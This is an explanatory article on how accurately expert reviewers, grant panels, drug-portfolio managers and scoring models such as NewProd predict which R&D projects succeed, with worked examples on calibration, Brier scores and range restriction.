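# How well expert reviewers predict which R&D projects will succeed

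## What reviewers are asked to predict

In expert project review, people who know a field judge proposed research and development (R&D) projects before anyone has results. Companies use it to choose products to develop, public funders to choose studies to fund, and investors to choose young firms to back. Every such judgment contains a prediction, because a reviewer who ranks project A above project B expects A to turn out better. Anyone who kept the original judgments can later check these predictions against the outcomes. How well the check works depends on exactly what the reviewer wrote down and what later counts as success, and both vary a lot between kinds of organisation.

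### Who judges, what they read and what they write down

In a company that makes products, the reviewers are usually a committee of managers. Many firms follow some version of Stage-Gate, which splits development into stages (desk research, business case, development, testing, launch) and puts a decision meeting, or gate, before each one. According to Stage-Gate, the firm that sells the method, the gatekeepers are business leaders from several departments. They read a summary of what the project team learned in the previous stage and judge the project on six criteria: strategic fit, competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, fit with the company's existing strengths, and financial reward against risk. They then let the project continue, kill it, put it on hold or send it back for more work. *Optimizing the Stage-Gate Process*, by Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt,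 describes companies that use a scorecard at the gate to rate and prioritise projects. The committee produces scores and a ranking, but its members don't normally state a probability.

Grant panels also produce scores, but more formally. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, at least three scientists write critiques of each application and give it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The panel normally discusses the better-scoring half of the applications, and then every member scores each one discussed, including members who didn't critique it. Members mark these final scores privately and weigh the criteria as they see fit, according to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases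 (NIAID). NIH averages the scores and multiplies by ten, so an average of 1.3 becomes 13. Some applications also get a percentile, which ranks them against the others that the same panel reviewed at its last three meetings (NINDS, *Scoring and Summary Statements*).

NIH is changing this procedure. Under its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels will discuss only 30–35% of their applications in the January 2027 round, which has more than 35,000 under review. In August 2026 NIH also proposed that panels still score applications, but that applicants and its own program staff see only one of three labels: "most competitive" for the top quarter, "competitive" for the next quarter, and "not discussed". Anyone who had only the labels would have much less information for comparing panel judgments with later results.

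Drug companies come closest to writing down a forecast that an outsider could check. A new medicine goes through small phase I trials for safety, phase II trials to see whether it works and at what dose, and large phase III trials to confirm the result. Before the expensive third phase, the company estimates the chance that the project will get through, called the probability of technical success (PTS) or simply the probability of success. *Improving the assessment of the probability of success* (Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by statisticians at Novartis, describes a common routine in which companies start with the industry-wide success rate for similar drugs, then let the project team raise or lower it based on what they know about this one. The paper proposes calculating the estimate from the phase II data, the industry rate and, where needed, expert opinion. Either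 way, the estimate goes to senior managers who have to weigh a whole portfolio of projects. GlaxoSmithKline's portfolio had 147 projects in 13 therapeutic areas at the end of 2010, according to *Portfolio Management in New Drug Development* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2014).

Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, mostly record a yes-or-no decision. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, surveyed 889 of them at 681 firms. A firm considers roughly 100 companies for each one it backs. Someone at the firm meets the managers of the promising ones, the partners review those that still look good, and the remaining companies go through due diligence, the investor's own investigation, which takes 118 hours and ten calls to references on average. About half of the firms then require a unanimous vote of the partners. Many investors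 set a target return, typically about five times their money, but a target is not an estimate of how likely the company is to reach it. Nearly half of the venture capitalists surveyed admit that they often decide on gut feeling.

### What counts as success, and when it arrives

A product committee can define success in at least two ways, as reaching the market or as making money there. Many products reach the market without making money, so a committee's record will look better or worse depending on the definition.

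The same ambiguity is sharper in the drug industry. Hampson and colleagues distinguish success in a trial, usually a statistically significant effect on the main measure, from success of the whole programme, which they define as regulatory approval with effects strong enough that health systems will pay for the drug. The same drug can have a 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the second, so a "probability of success" is close to meaningless unless the event is specified. Earlier in development, the question is narrower still. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Concept and application of the probability of pharmacological success (PoPS)*, estimate the chance that most patients can get enough of the intended effect while few face a safety risk.

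For investors, success is the cash they get back when a company lists on a stock exchange or is sold. Because the size of the return matters as well as the chance of getting it, an investor can reasonably rank a company that will probably fail above one that will probably succeed. A one-in-ten chance of getting back 100 times the stake is worth 10 times the stake on average, while a four-in-five chance of doubling it is worth 1.6 times.

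Grant reviewers are given the vaguest outcome to predict. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* defines the overall score as the likelihood that a project will "exert a sustained, powerful influence" on its field, but sets no date or measure for that influence. Researchers therefore test the scores against proxy outcomes, which are measurable results that stand in for influence. *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (2018) lists citations, patents, licences and later funding among them.

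The time it takes to learn the outcome also varies. A modest new product can be on sale within two years of the committee's decision. A single drug trial can produce results in about the same time, and a grant can produce its first papers, though citations take longer to accumulate. Ding and colleagues cite a range of 4 to 16 years for a whole drug programme, so a manager who joins a drug company's portfolio board at fifty may retire before the outcomes of all her first year's projects are known. A venture fund typically runs for ten years, with a possible extension of up to three more.

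Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, involves the same kind of choice. An alignment agenda is a research programme built around one approach to this problem. Researchers pursuing one agenda try to read a model's internal computations well enough to spot dangerous goals, while those pursuing another try to get AI systems to help people check work that is too hard to check unaided. Skilled researchers, computing power and time are scarce, so laboratories and funders have to favour some agendas over others long before anyone knows which will work, if anyone ever does.

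### Ten invented projects

Suppose a company plans ten projects, A to J, and three reviewers each give every project a probability of success before it starts. Some years later, A, B and D have succeeded and the other seven have failed. The base rate, the share of all comparable projects that succeed, is 30%.

| Project | Outcome | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeded | 95% | 30% | 52% |
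| B | succeeded | 90% | 30% | 48% |
| C | failed | 85% | 30% | 44% |
| D | succeeded | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| E | failed | 75% | 30% | 36% |
| F | failed | 70% | 30% | 32% |
| G | failed | 60% | 30% | 24% |
| H | failed | 50% | 30% | 16% |
| I | failed | 40% | 30% | 8% |
| J | failed | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Average | 30% succeeded | 67.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Brier score | | 0.269 | 0.210 | 0.138 |

Ruth is good at discrimination, which means ranking projects that later succeed above projects that later fail. One way to measure it is to pair every success with every failure, which gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs, and count how often the reviewer gave the success the higher probability. Ruth got 20 of the 21 right, and her only mistake was ranking C above D. Omar gave every project the same probability, so he separated none of the pairs.

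Reviewers are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the projects they put at 30% succeed. Omar's forecasts match exactly. Ruth's are poorly calibrated, since her probabilities add up to six or seven successes and there were three. Åstebro and Koehler (2007) explain the usual check in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, which is to group forecasts of similar size and plot the share that came true against the average forecast in each group. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overestimates fall below it. Ten projects are far too few for such a plot. Kolassa uses a made-up set of 64 forecasts in *The Brier score and its decomposition*. Nine of the twelve events forecast at 75% happened, which is perfect calibration, but two of the eight forecast at 0% also happened.

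The Brier score puts both qualities into one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Ruth gave project A a 95% chance and it succeeded, so her squared error is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. She gave project C an 85% chance and it failed, so her squared error is (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225. Her ten squared errors add up to 2.6875, for an average score of 0.269. Omar gave every project a 30% chance, so his squared error is 0.49 for each of the three successes and 0.09 for each of the seven failures. These add up to 2.10, for a score of 0.210. Lower is better, so Omar beats Ruth even though his forecasts don't distinguish between the projects.

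The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to report anything but what they believed. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by writing 30%, and a worse 0.30 by writing 0%. Brier added the error on rain to the error on no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his scores are double the modern ones. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and a constant 30% forecast scored 0.42, twice Omar's 0.21.

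A Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score for stating the base rate every time. That benchmark is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which is 0.21 here but only 0.09 where one project in ten succeeds. A reviewer of such unlikely projects can therefore get an impressive-looking 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular project. Meteorologists call improvement over such a benchmark "skill", as the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research explains. By that measure, Lena's skill is positive and Ruth's is negative.

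Lena ranks the projects in the same order as Ruth, but her probabilities are lower and closer together. If the company has money for exactly three projects, Ruth's overconfidence doesn't matter, because both reviewers pick A, B and C, and two of the three succeed. It matters when the company is deciding whether a project deserves money at all, and so how large the budget should be. Hampson and colleagues give the approximate rule that drug companies use: the probability of success times the value of the rewards, minus the costs. If project F would bring in $200 million and costs $100 million, it is worth $40 million at Ruth's 70% and loses $36 million at Lena's 32%.

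Reliability is the extent to which different reviewers, or the same reviewer on two occasions, give the same project the same score. (Meteorologists use the word to mean calibration.) Ruth and Lena agree perfectly on the order of the projects but hardly agree on the probabilities, so their reliability is high for rankings and low for probabilities. Reliable predictions aren't necessarily useful. Omar would give the same ten numbers again next month, but that consistency doesn't make them more useful.

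Predictive validity is how strongly scores given before a project starts go with its later outcome. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Ruth's correlation is 0.66. Lena's is also 0.66, because a correlation ignores the general level of the numbers and how far apart they lie. Omar's can't be calculated, since his forecasts never vary. Because correlation ignores level, it can be used for scorecards and grant panels, whose scores are not probabilities and so have no calibration or Brier score. (On NIH's scale, where 1 is best, a good panel's scores would correlate negatively with success.) However, organisations mostly see outcomes only for the projects they fund. If this company had funded only A to D, range restriction would have lowered Ruth's correlation from 0.66 to 0.26, with no change in her judgment.

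## How to test whether a ranking predicts success

Researchers rarely check a panel's old scores against later results. *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* found only 48 studies that had attempted something like this for research funding. The hardest part is usually finding out what happened to the projects the panel rejected.

### The procedure

The organisation should save every reviewer's score for every project on the day of the decision, together with the question the reviewer was answering. Nobody can reconstruct these later, because people who know a project failed tend to remember having doubted it.

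Before anyone looks at the results, the analyst should specify what counts as success, by what date, and according to which data. An analyst who tries five measures of success over three time periods runs fifteen tests. If the tests are independent and the scores are unrelated to any of the outcomes, there is about a 54% chance that at least one test will pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

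The outcome also has to match what the reviewers were judging. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a study by Teplitskiy and Bakanic of 167 articles in the *American Sociological Review*, which found no significant relationship between reviewers' scores and later citations. They then read a sample of the reviews, none of which discussed how many citations the article was likely to get. Most comments were general impressions, specific criticisms or remarks on the soundness of the argument. The reviewers may have been good at judging soundness, but citation counts couldn't show whether they were.

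The test should also include rejected projects, because the base rate is unknown without them. The success rate of the selected group is normally higher than that of all applicants, as *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) points out. In the invented example, if the company had funded only A to D of its ten projects, three of the four would have succeeded. Using 75% as the base rate for the next ten proposals would then predict far too many successes, since the true rate was 30%.

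Finally, the panel needs competitors. One is the base rate, or equivalently a lottery. Another is a simple rule that costs almost nothing to apply, such as choosing the applicants with the best track records. Li (2015), in *How Effective is Peer Review?*, an economist's presentation to NIH, explains why this matters. A reviewer who reasons that someone with a strong publication record will probably do serious work has added nothing, since anyone could get that from a CV. A reviewer who notices that the proposal is more of the same has added something. Li separates the two with a regression:

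outcome = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × score + applicant's record + error

The record includes past publications, citations, grants and the applicant's institution. If *b*₁ is still clearly different from zero with all of that in the equation, the reviewers knew something that wasn't on the CV. (For NIH grants, *b*₁ shrank by about a quarter but didn't disappear.)

A more direct test compares the panel's choices with the same number of applicants picked by a simple rule. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2009) came close to this with applicants to a Dutch research council and a European molecular biology organisation. It compared applicants by h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. In psychology, the 119 applicants the panel chose averaged 3.1 for the three years after applying,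 against 2.4 for the 251 it rejected. But the 119 rejected applicants with the highest citation rates before applying, in effect those a simple rule would have picked from the rejects, averaged 3.5. Their lead over the panel's choices may be due to chance, as most of the differences in the later period weren't statistically significant. The rule also had an advantage, since past citation rates and a later h-index measure similar things.

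### When only the winners are visible

Most organisations can't run the full test, because they don't know how their rejected projects would have turned out. They can only compare scores with outcomes among the projects they funded, where range restriction lowers the correlation, as it did Ruth's in the ten-project example. Applicants' scores run from hopeless to excellent, and much of a panel's skill may lie in telling the hopeless projects from the excellent ones. Funded projects have nearly the same scores, but luck and everything else that affects the outcome vary about as much among them as among all applicants.

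The size of the fall depends on how much narrower the range has become. Let *R* be the correlation among all applicants, *r* the correlation among the funded ones, and *u* the standard deviation of the funded projects' scores divided by that of all scores. Then:

*r* = *uR* / √(1 − *R*² + *u*²*R*²)

This rearranges the psychologist Robert Thorndike's formula, which Pfaffel and colleagues give for the reverse task of estimating *R* from *r*. Suppose scores correlate 0.50 with outcomes among all applicants, and the funder supports only the top 10%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the spread within that top 10% is about 0.41 of the full spread. The numerator is 0.41 × 0.50, or about 0.206. The denominator is the square root of 1 − 0.25 + (0.169 × 0.25), or 0.890. Dividing 0.206 by 0.890 gives an *r* of 0.23.

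Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in outcomes that the scores account for, which is 25% among all applicants but about 5% among the funded ones. Real funding programs can be this selective. The sample in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* consists of 227 successful applications out of 2,063.

An analyst who knows *r* and *u* can run the calculation backwards:

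*R* = *r* / √(*u*² + *r*²(1 − *u*²))

With 100 funded projects, the estimate is still imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true correlation among funded projects of about 0.04 to 0.41. Correction widens that range to roughly 0.09 to 0.74, so the panel could be nearly useless or very good at predicting success.

The correction also requires a straight-line relationship between scores and outcomes, a similar scatter around the line at every score, and a funder who goes strictly by the scores. It works less well when the outcome is simply success or failure. Thorndike's example was a test for trainee pilots, which correlated 0.64 with passing the course when everyone was admitted. Among the 13% with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18, whereas the formula would give about 0.34 for that group. For pass-or-fail outcomes, Pfaffel and colleagues recommend using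 the selected cases to simulate plausible outcomes for the missing ones many times and averaging the results. In their simulations, this was more accurate than Thorndike's formula. It still assumes that the pattern among funded projects holds for rejected ones.

The psychologist Cyril Burt, quoted in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it orders the people it selected. But the correlation between scores and outcomes among only those selected is the right measure for some decisions. A funder that wants to give its top-scoring grantees bigger budgets than those who barely got in needs to know whether scores predict success within the funded group.

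### The dispute over funded grants

Lindner and Nakamura, two officials at the NIH office that manages most of its peer review, took the objection further in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015). They argued that comparing the scores of funded grants with their later citations is not a valid test of NIH's panels. Of the 39,337 applications they examined from 2007 and 2008 for NIH's standard research grant, NIH funded 17.4%, and 97% of the funded ones had scores in the best 30%.

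Range restriction was only part of the problem. About 15% of the grants went to applications whose scores alone would not have won funding. NIH staff picked these because they stood out from others with similar scores, so little can be inferred from their results about the others. Staff also negotiate with applicants before making an award. The applicant may fix a weak design or drop an unnecessary experiment, but the score doesn't change. NIH cut budgets and durations most for the grants with the worst scores, which Lindner and Nakamura take as a sign of how much those projects had changed. They also reject citations as a measure of impact. Nobody had run the test they consider proper, which would fund projects at random across the whole range of scores, run them exactly as proposed, and use an outcome measure that rewards correct results.

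Most of these problems push the correlation towards zero, including range restriction and the practice of picking out the most promising low-scoring projects and then repairing them. Finding no correlation among funded grants is therefore weak evidence that the panels were guessing. These problems cast less doubt on a positive finding, such as Li and Agha's result, described by Clancy, that better scores went with more citations among funded NIH grants. However, projects with better scores also kept more of the money they had asked for when budgets were cut, and the extra money may have produced some of the extra papers.

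Another approach is to study projects that a panel rejected but that went ahead anyway. In 2009, NIH used money from a US economic stimulus law to fund proposals that would normally have missed out. Park, Lee and Kim, whose study Clancy also describes, found that these projects did somewhat worse than regular grants. This evidence covers some lower-ranked proposals, but not the lowest-ranked, and NIH still chose which ones to fund.

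Rejected papers are easier to track than rejected grant proposals, because authors often post them online or publish them elsewhere. Clancy reports that Card and DellaVigna tracked about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Even among the rejected papers, those with better reviews later received more citations.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, compared several ways of accepting a few more papers from a set of 10,625 that a machine-learning conference had rejected. With extra places equal to 10% of the year's accepted papers, choosing by the panel's average score gave better citation results than a lottery, while choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as the lottery. Wang could verify later citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. Many of the others were probably never published, and if those had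 mostly scored badly, the panel's real advantage was larger than the measured one. A finished paper is easier to judge than a plan, so results from conferences and journals probably overstate how well reviewers can judge proposals.

### When a good score causes the success

Comparing funded projects with rejected ones raises a different problem, because the funding itself can improve a project's results. High-scoring projects get grants that pay for staff and equipment, so even a panel that scored at random could appear to predict success. Within a company, rejection can ensure failure, since a product the committee rejects never reaches the market unless someone else makes it. Advice alone can have a similar effect. An inventor who hears that an idea is hopeless may abandon it, and the idea then counts as a correctly predicted failure.

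This makes some of the evidence hard to interpret. *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* reports that 91% of the studies that included unfunded applicants found at least some predictive validity, compared with 71% of those that didn't. The wider range of scores may have made the reviewers' skill easier to detect, or the funding may have improved the winners' results.

A strict funding cut-off helps separate the effect of winning an award from the panel's ability to predict success. Applicants just above and just below the line have almost the same scores, so which side they land on is largely luck. If outcomes jump at the line, the award caused the jump. If outcomes rise steadily with the score on both sides, the panel detected real differences between applicants.

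*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants who narrowly won or narrowly lost a Dutch early-career grant worth €250,000. Over the next eight years, narrow winners received more than twice as much money from later competitions as narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 excluding the original grant. They were also more likely to have become full professors by 2018 (28% against 19%). Part of the funding gap arose because fewer narrow losers applied for the next grant up (40%, against 59% of narrow winners). Publications and citations didn't jump at the funding line. Applicants with better ranks had more of both, and this pattern was the same before and after the competition.

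So the size of the problem depends on the outcome measured. A validity test that used later funding would have credited this panel with predicting success that its own award had caused, while a test that used citations would mostly have avoided the error. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren likewise found that a standard NIH grant added only about one publication over five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that researchers who lose an NIH grant often find money elsewhere. The small effect is reassuring for tests that count papers, but these estimates come mainly from applicants near the funding cutoff. They also don't apply to a drug candidate or a start-up that has no other source of money.

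### Outcomes that share the reviewers' opinions

Of the 48 studies in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, 69% used publications or citations as a proxy outcome, and only a quarter used more than one measure.

The people who cite a paper belong to the same community as those who reviewed the proposal. If most of a field believes a mistaken theory, reviewers will give high scores to proposals that assume it, and colleagues will cite the papers that follow. The scores will then correlate well with citation impact, although both reflect the same mistake. Lindner and Nakamura add that researchers choose references partly to persuade readers, and that papers with exaggerated or invalid results often get more citations than sounder ones.

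Follow-on funding has the same weakness, arguably to a greater degree. Another panel awards the next grant and may well know about the first, while a start-up's next investment round reflects what other investors believe about the company, well before anyone gets their money back. A proxy is more convincing when it comes from a different group of people. Li, for example, also counted patents that built on the grants' publications.

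Proxies are noisy too. Suppose only half of the variation in citation counts reflects real differences in importance and the rest is chance. A true correlation of 0.50 between review scores and importance then shrinks to 0.50 × √0.5, or 0.35, before any selection takes place. If the funder supports only the top 10%, it falls to about 0.15. A reader could easily dismiss that result, even though the panel would be fairly good. Clancy warns against blaming every weak correlation on these effects, though. Other studies find stronger relationships between citations and the factors they examine, so some of the weakness probably lies in the reviews themselves.

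### When a few successes outweigh everything else

In research and venture investing, outcomes can be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects account for most of the total value. This makes a short track record almost meaningless as a test of skill. Suppose one project in a hundred is a huge success and the others have little value. Someone who picks 20 projects at random has an 18% chance of including at least one success. A panel that is twice as good as chance, so that 2% of its picks succeed, has a 33% chance. The better panel will therefore have no successes about two times in three, and the random picker will sometimes appear highly skilled. With 1,000 picks, chance would yield about ten successes and the better panel about twenty, which is usually enough to tell them apart, but few organisations fund that many comparable projects.

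Stories about famous misses have the same problem. Clancy reports a finding by Siler, Lee and Bero that three leading medical journals had rejected the 14 submissions that went on to collect the most citations. But if journals accept one submission in twenty, random selection would also reject all 14 about half the time.

Analysts can reduce the influence of a few giant outcomes by taking logarithms. Two teams analysed the same NIH data and disagreed about whether scores predict anything below the top few percent. Clancy suspects this is because one used raw citation counts and the other used logarithms, which he prefers for data this uneven. But on a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 citations to 20 counts as much as the step from 1,000 to 2,000, so a panel could do well by separating mediocre projects from decent ones while missing every breakthrough. A funder who cares mainly about breakthroughs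 should also count them directly, as Li did with papers in the top 0.1% by citations, although this takes much more data.

### Checklist for reading a validity claim

- Did someone record the scores before the projects started, and do the records cover every project that the panel considered?
- Did the analysts choose the outcome and the deadline before seeing results, and were the reviewers trying to predict that outcome?
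- What happened to the rejected projects? If nobody knows, how narrow was the range of scores among the funded ones?
- Could the money, or the verdict itself, have caused the success or failure?
- Who produces the outcome measure, and do they share the reviewers' beliefs?
- How much of the outcome measure is noise?
- Would a lottery or a simple rule have done as well with the same number of places?
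- How many projects are in the sample, and does the result survive without the two or three biggest successes?

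## Scoring models for new industrial products

A company that distrusts its committee's overall impressions can use a scoring model, which is a list of criteria for rating each project plus a rule for combining the ratings into one score. The simplest rule is a weighted sum. Suppose a company gives product advantage a weight of 3, fit with its existing business a weight of 2 and market size a weight of 1. A project rated 8, 5 and 6 out of 10 on these criteria then scores 24 + 10 + 6 = 40 out of 60.

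It's easy to draw up such a list but hard to know what the weights should be. Robert Cooper, the Canadian business professor who created Stage-Gate, considered the screening models of his day "largely speculative and arbitrary". *An empirically derived new product project selection model* (Cooper, 1981) instead derived its weights from data on 195 real projects. Several groups later tried the resulting model, NewProd, on other projects, so it has a longer test record than most.

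### How NewProd turns ratings into a score

Cooper sent questionnaires to 150 Canadian firms, and 103 replied, according to *新製品開発の成功要因*, a Japanese paper on why new products succeed. The firms described 102 successes and 93 failures on 77 variables, which covered the market, the product, its fit with the firm and how well the firm carried out the work. A product counted as a success if its profit exceeded the minimum the firm found acceptable.

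Cooper later cut the list to 48 variables and then to 30. He used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions with similar patterns of answers. Product superiority, for example, combines six questions, including whether the product has unique features and whether it is of higher quality than its competitors. Green (1996), in *New Product Entry Success*, a doctoral thesis on models of this kind, gives the weights of the eight factors in the 48-variable version:

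| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Product superiority, quality and uniqueness | +1.744 |
| Fit with the company's overall resources | +1.138 |
| Market need, growth and size | +0.801 |
| Economic advantage to the user | +0.722 |
| Newness to the firm | −0.354 |
| Fit with the company's technical resources | +0.342 |
| Competition in the market | −0.301 |
| Custom or specialised product | −0.225 |

The score is the weighted sum of the factors plus a constant of 0.328. Each factor measures how far a project lies from the average, in standard deviations, so a project that is average on every factor scores 0.328. A product that is one standard deviation above average on superiority but one standard deviation newer to the firm than average scores 0.328 + 1.744 − 0.354 = 1.718. The model's typical error was 2.73 points, about twice the difference between these two scores.

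The weights depend on which firms the researchers study. Green describes a Stanford project on high-technology companies, where the excellence of the R&D organisation mattered most and product superiority wasn't a separate factor. Managers also seem to screen projects by different criteria from NewProd's. Cooper and de Brentani found that financial potential had the most influence on whether managers accepted or rejected a project, while the product's advantage over its rivals came fourth.

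### What "73 to 84% accurate" means

*The NewProd System* (Cooper, 1992) reports that NewProd was 73–84% accurate in tests in North America and Europe. According to Green's list of the individual tests, it correctly classified 84% of the 195 projects Cooper had built it from, but a formula nearly always fits its own data better than new data. It also correctly classified 80% of 60 projects at Procter & Gamble and 73% of 179 new North American projects. The 73% is the best guide of these because it comes from the largest set of new cases.

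Even 73% probably overstates how well the model would do on projects that haven't started. Cooper's respondents rated their products after the results were known, so hindsight may have biased their answers, especially on product superiority, the factor with the largest weight. Green adds that respondents had to recall products from roughly the previous five years, and that the older products had more time to succeed. The sample also leaves out products that firms cancelled before launch, so a factor that reliably gets projects cancelled early may look unimportant.

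Tests of this kind also tend to use clear successes and clear failures, which are easier to tell apart than ordinary projects. Suppose a reviewer's scores correlate 0.40 with outcomes and both follow a bell curve. If the reviewer predicts whether each project will end up in the better or worse half, about 63% of the predictions will be right. If the test includes only the best tenth and the worst tenth of projects, the same reviewer will be right about 77% of the time.

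About half of Cooper's 195 projects were successes, a much higher share than among the new ideas a company screens. An earlier version of NewProd correctly classified 89.2% of the successes and 78.5% of the failures, so 82% of the projects it classified as successes had succeeded. If only 110 of 1,000 ideas would succeed, the same rates would lead the model to classify 98 successes and 191 failures as successes, and only 34% of the ideas it selected would succeed.

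### The Dutch test and the lighting products

In *A Dutch test with the NewProd-Model*, Bronnenberg and van Engelen (1988) doubted on theoretical grounds that the model was reliable or valid, and tested it on nine clear successes and ten clear failures that Dutch companies had already marketed. NewProd classified 16 of the 19 products correctly (84%), the same rate as in Cooper's own data. With so few products, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 97%.

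Despite the match with Cooper's figure, they remained unconvinced. They found that the predictions varied too much for a company to rely on, except for clear-cut projects, and companies most need help with the unclear ones. They also objected to the weighted sum, because it lets a superb product make up for a hopeless market, whereas in reality a single weakness may make a project fail.

They therefore set a minimum for each factor and predicted failure for any project that fell below one of them. This raised the number of correct predictions to 18 out of 19, or 95%. The idea is sensible, but the 95% is weak evidence for it, because they tested the minimums on the same 19 projects that had exposed the problem. A minimum can only change a predicted success to a predicted failure, so at least two of NewProd's three errors must have been failed projects that it had predicted would succeed. Because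 each factor has its own minimum, it isn't hard to find values that catch two known failures.

Bronnenberg and van Engelen also set aside nine products that were not yet on the market, so they could later compare the predictions with results nobody knew when the predictions were made. That would have been a much better test, though nine products are too few for a firm conclusion. Green's 1996 list of NewProd tests includes only the 19 marketed products.

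Baker and Albaum (1986), in *Modeling New Product Screening Decisions*, reduced one of these problems by using raters who hadn't worked on the products. They briefed 86 new-product managers from 76 Fortune 500 companies on six lighting products that another manufacturer had developed. The managers rated each product on 33 criteria, and Baker and Albaum compared the predictions of several scoring models with the manufacturer's results.

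The study is better evidence of the ratings' reliability than of their accuracy. Åstebro and Koehler report that the ratings had Cronbach's alphas of 0.84 to 0.96, where 1 means perfect consistency. But the 86 managers rated only six products, so there were only six outcomes to predict, and someone tossing a coin would get at least five of them right 11% of the time.

### The Canadian inventor programme

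The best evidence comes from an advice service for inventors at the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, which kept the ratings it made before anyone knew the outcomes. It evaluated more than 13,000 ideas between 1976 and 2000. In 1995 it charged about US$185 per review, and inventors had spent an average of C$6,625 on their ideas before applying.

Analysts, usually engineers, read the inventor's questionnaire and any patent applications, sketches or test reports, and looked up a few similar ideas in the centre's library of past reviews. They avoided personal contact with the inventor. They rated each idea A (very good), B (moderate) or C (critical flaw) on each of 37 criteria, such as technical feasibility, production cost, likely competition, patent protection and profitability.

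The analyst then gave the idea an overall grade from A to E, without using a formula. According to the senior analyst, a critical flaw on even one criterion usually meant a D or an E, while analysts more or less added up the ratings of ideas with few or no flaws. Colleagues discussed the case at a meeting and agreed on the final grade. A review took five to seven hours of work.

Åstebro and Koehler used telephone surveys to find out whether the inventors had ever started to sell their inventions. Their main sample contains 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993, of which 60 reached the market. A second sample covers 465 ideas from 1994 to 2001.

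| Grade and advice | Ideas, 1989–93 | Reached market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B: may go ahead, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C: go ahead, returns likely modest | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful, further work not recommended | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |
| All | 559 | 11% | 465 | 9% |

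In the first sample, successful ideas usually had better grades than failed ones. If each success is paired with each failure, as in the example of Ruth and Omar, the success had the better grade in 71% of pairs and the same grade in another 20%. If grades A to C are treated as predictions of success and D and E as predictions of failure, the correlation between predictions and outcomes is 0.38.

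Among the inventions that reached the market, those with higher grades also tended to earn higher returns. The median return on investment was 26% for those with an A or B, −13.2% for those with a C and −28.5% for the few with a D.

### Why predicting failure every time looks better

By the same rule, the experts classified 441 of the 559 ideas correctly (78.9%), including 45 of the 60 successes. Predicting failure for every idea would have been more accurate, with 499 correct (89.3%), but would have identified none of the successes.

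But 103 of the 148 ideas they favoured never reached the market. Whether that is a bad record depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. An investor who backs a failure might lose the stake, whereas passing over a success might cost many times as much. The percentage of correct predictions counts both mistakes equally, which makes it a poor measure when success is rare. It's more useful to know that 30% of the favoured ideas reached the market, compared with under 4% of the rest.

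### Did the advice cause the failures?

Low grades could have caused some of the failures by discouraging inventors, although inventors did not have to follow the advice and third parties gave no particular benefits to those with good grades.

Åstebro and Koehler rely on a separate analysis by Åstebro and Chen, who estimated how much the advice changed an idea's chance of reaching the market after allowing for the idea's expected quality. The effect was small, and inventors' effort depended mostly on the idea's quality. This makes it unlikely that discouragement explains the whole gap between 71% and 4%. But this statistical adjustment depends on how well the available data measure quality. A cleaner test would have withheld the advice from some inventors at random.

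The analysts ranked the ideas well even though they learned little about what happened to them. Staff at the centre clipped newspaper articles about past clients when they came across them, but this coverage was patchy and probably favoured successes. In 1997, after the whole first sample had been assessed, the centre received its first figures on how many ideas reached the market. The analysts did have other help, including a fixed procedure, criticism from colleagues and a single senior analyst who trained the others from 1981 to 2000. So experts can rank projects usefully without regular feedback on outcomes, at least when they see hundreds of fairly similar cases.

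### Good ranking, doubtful probabilities

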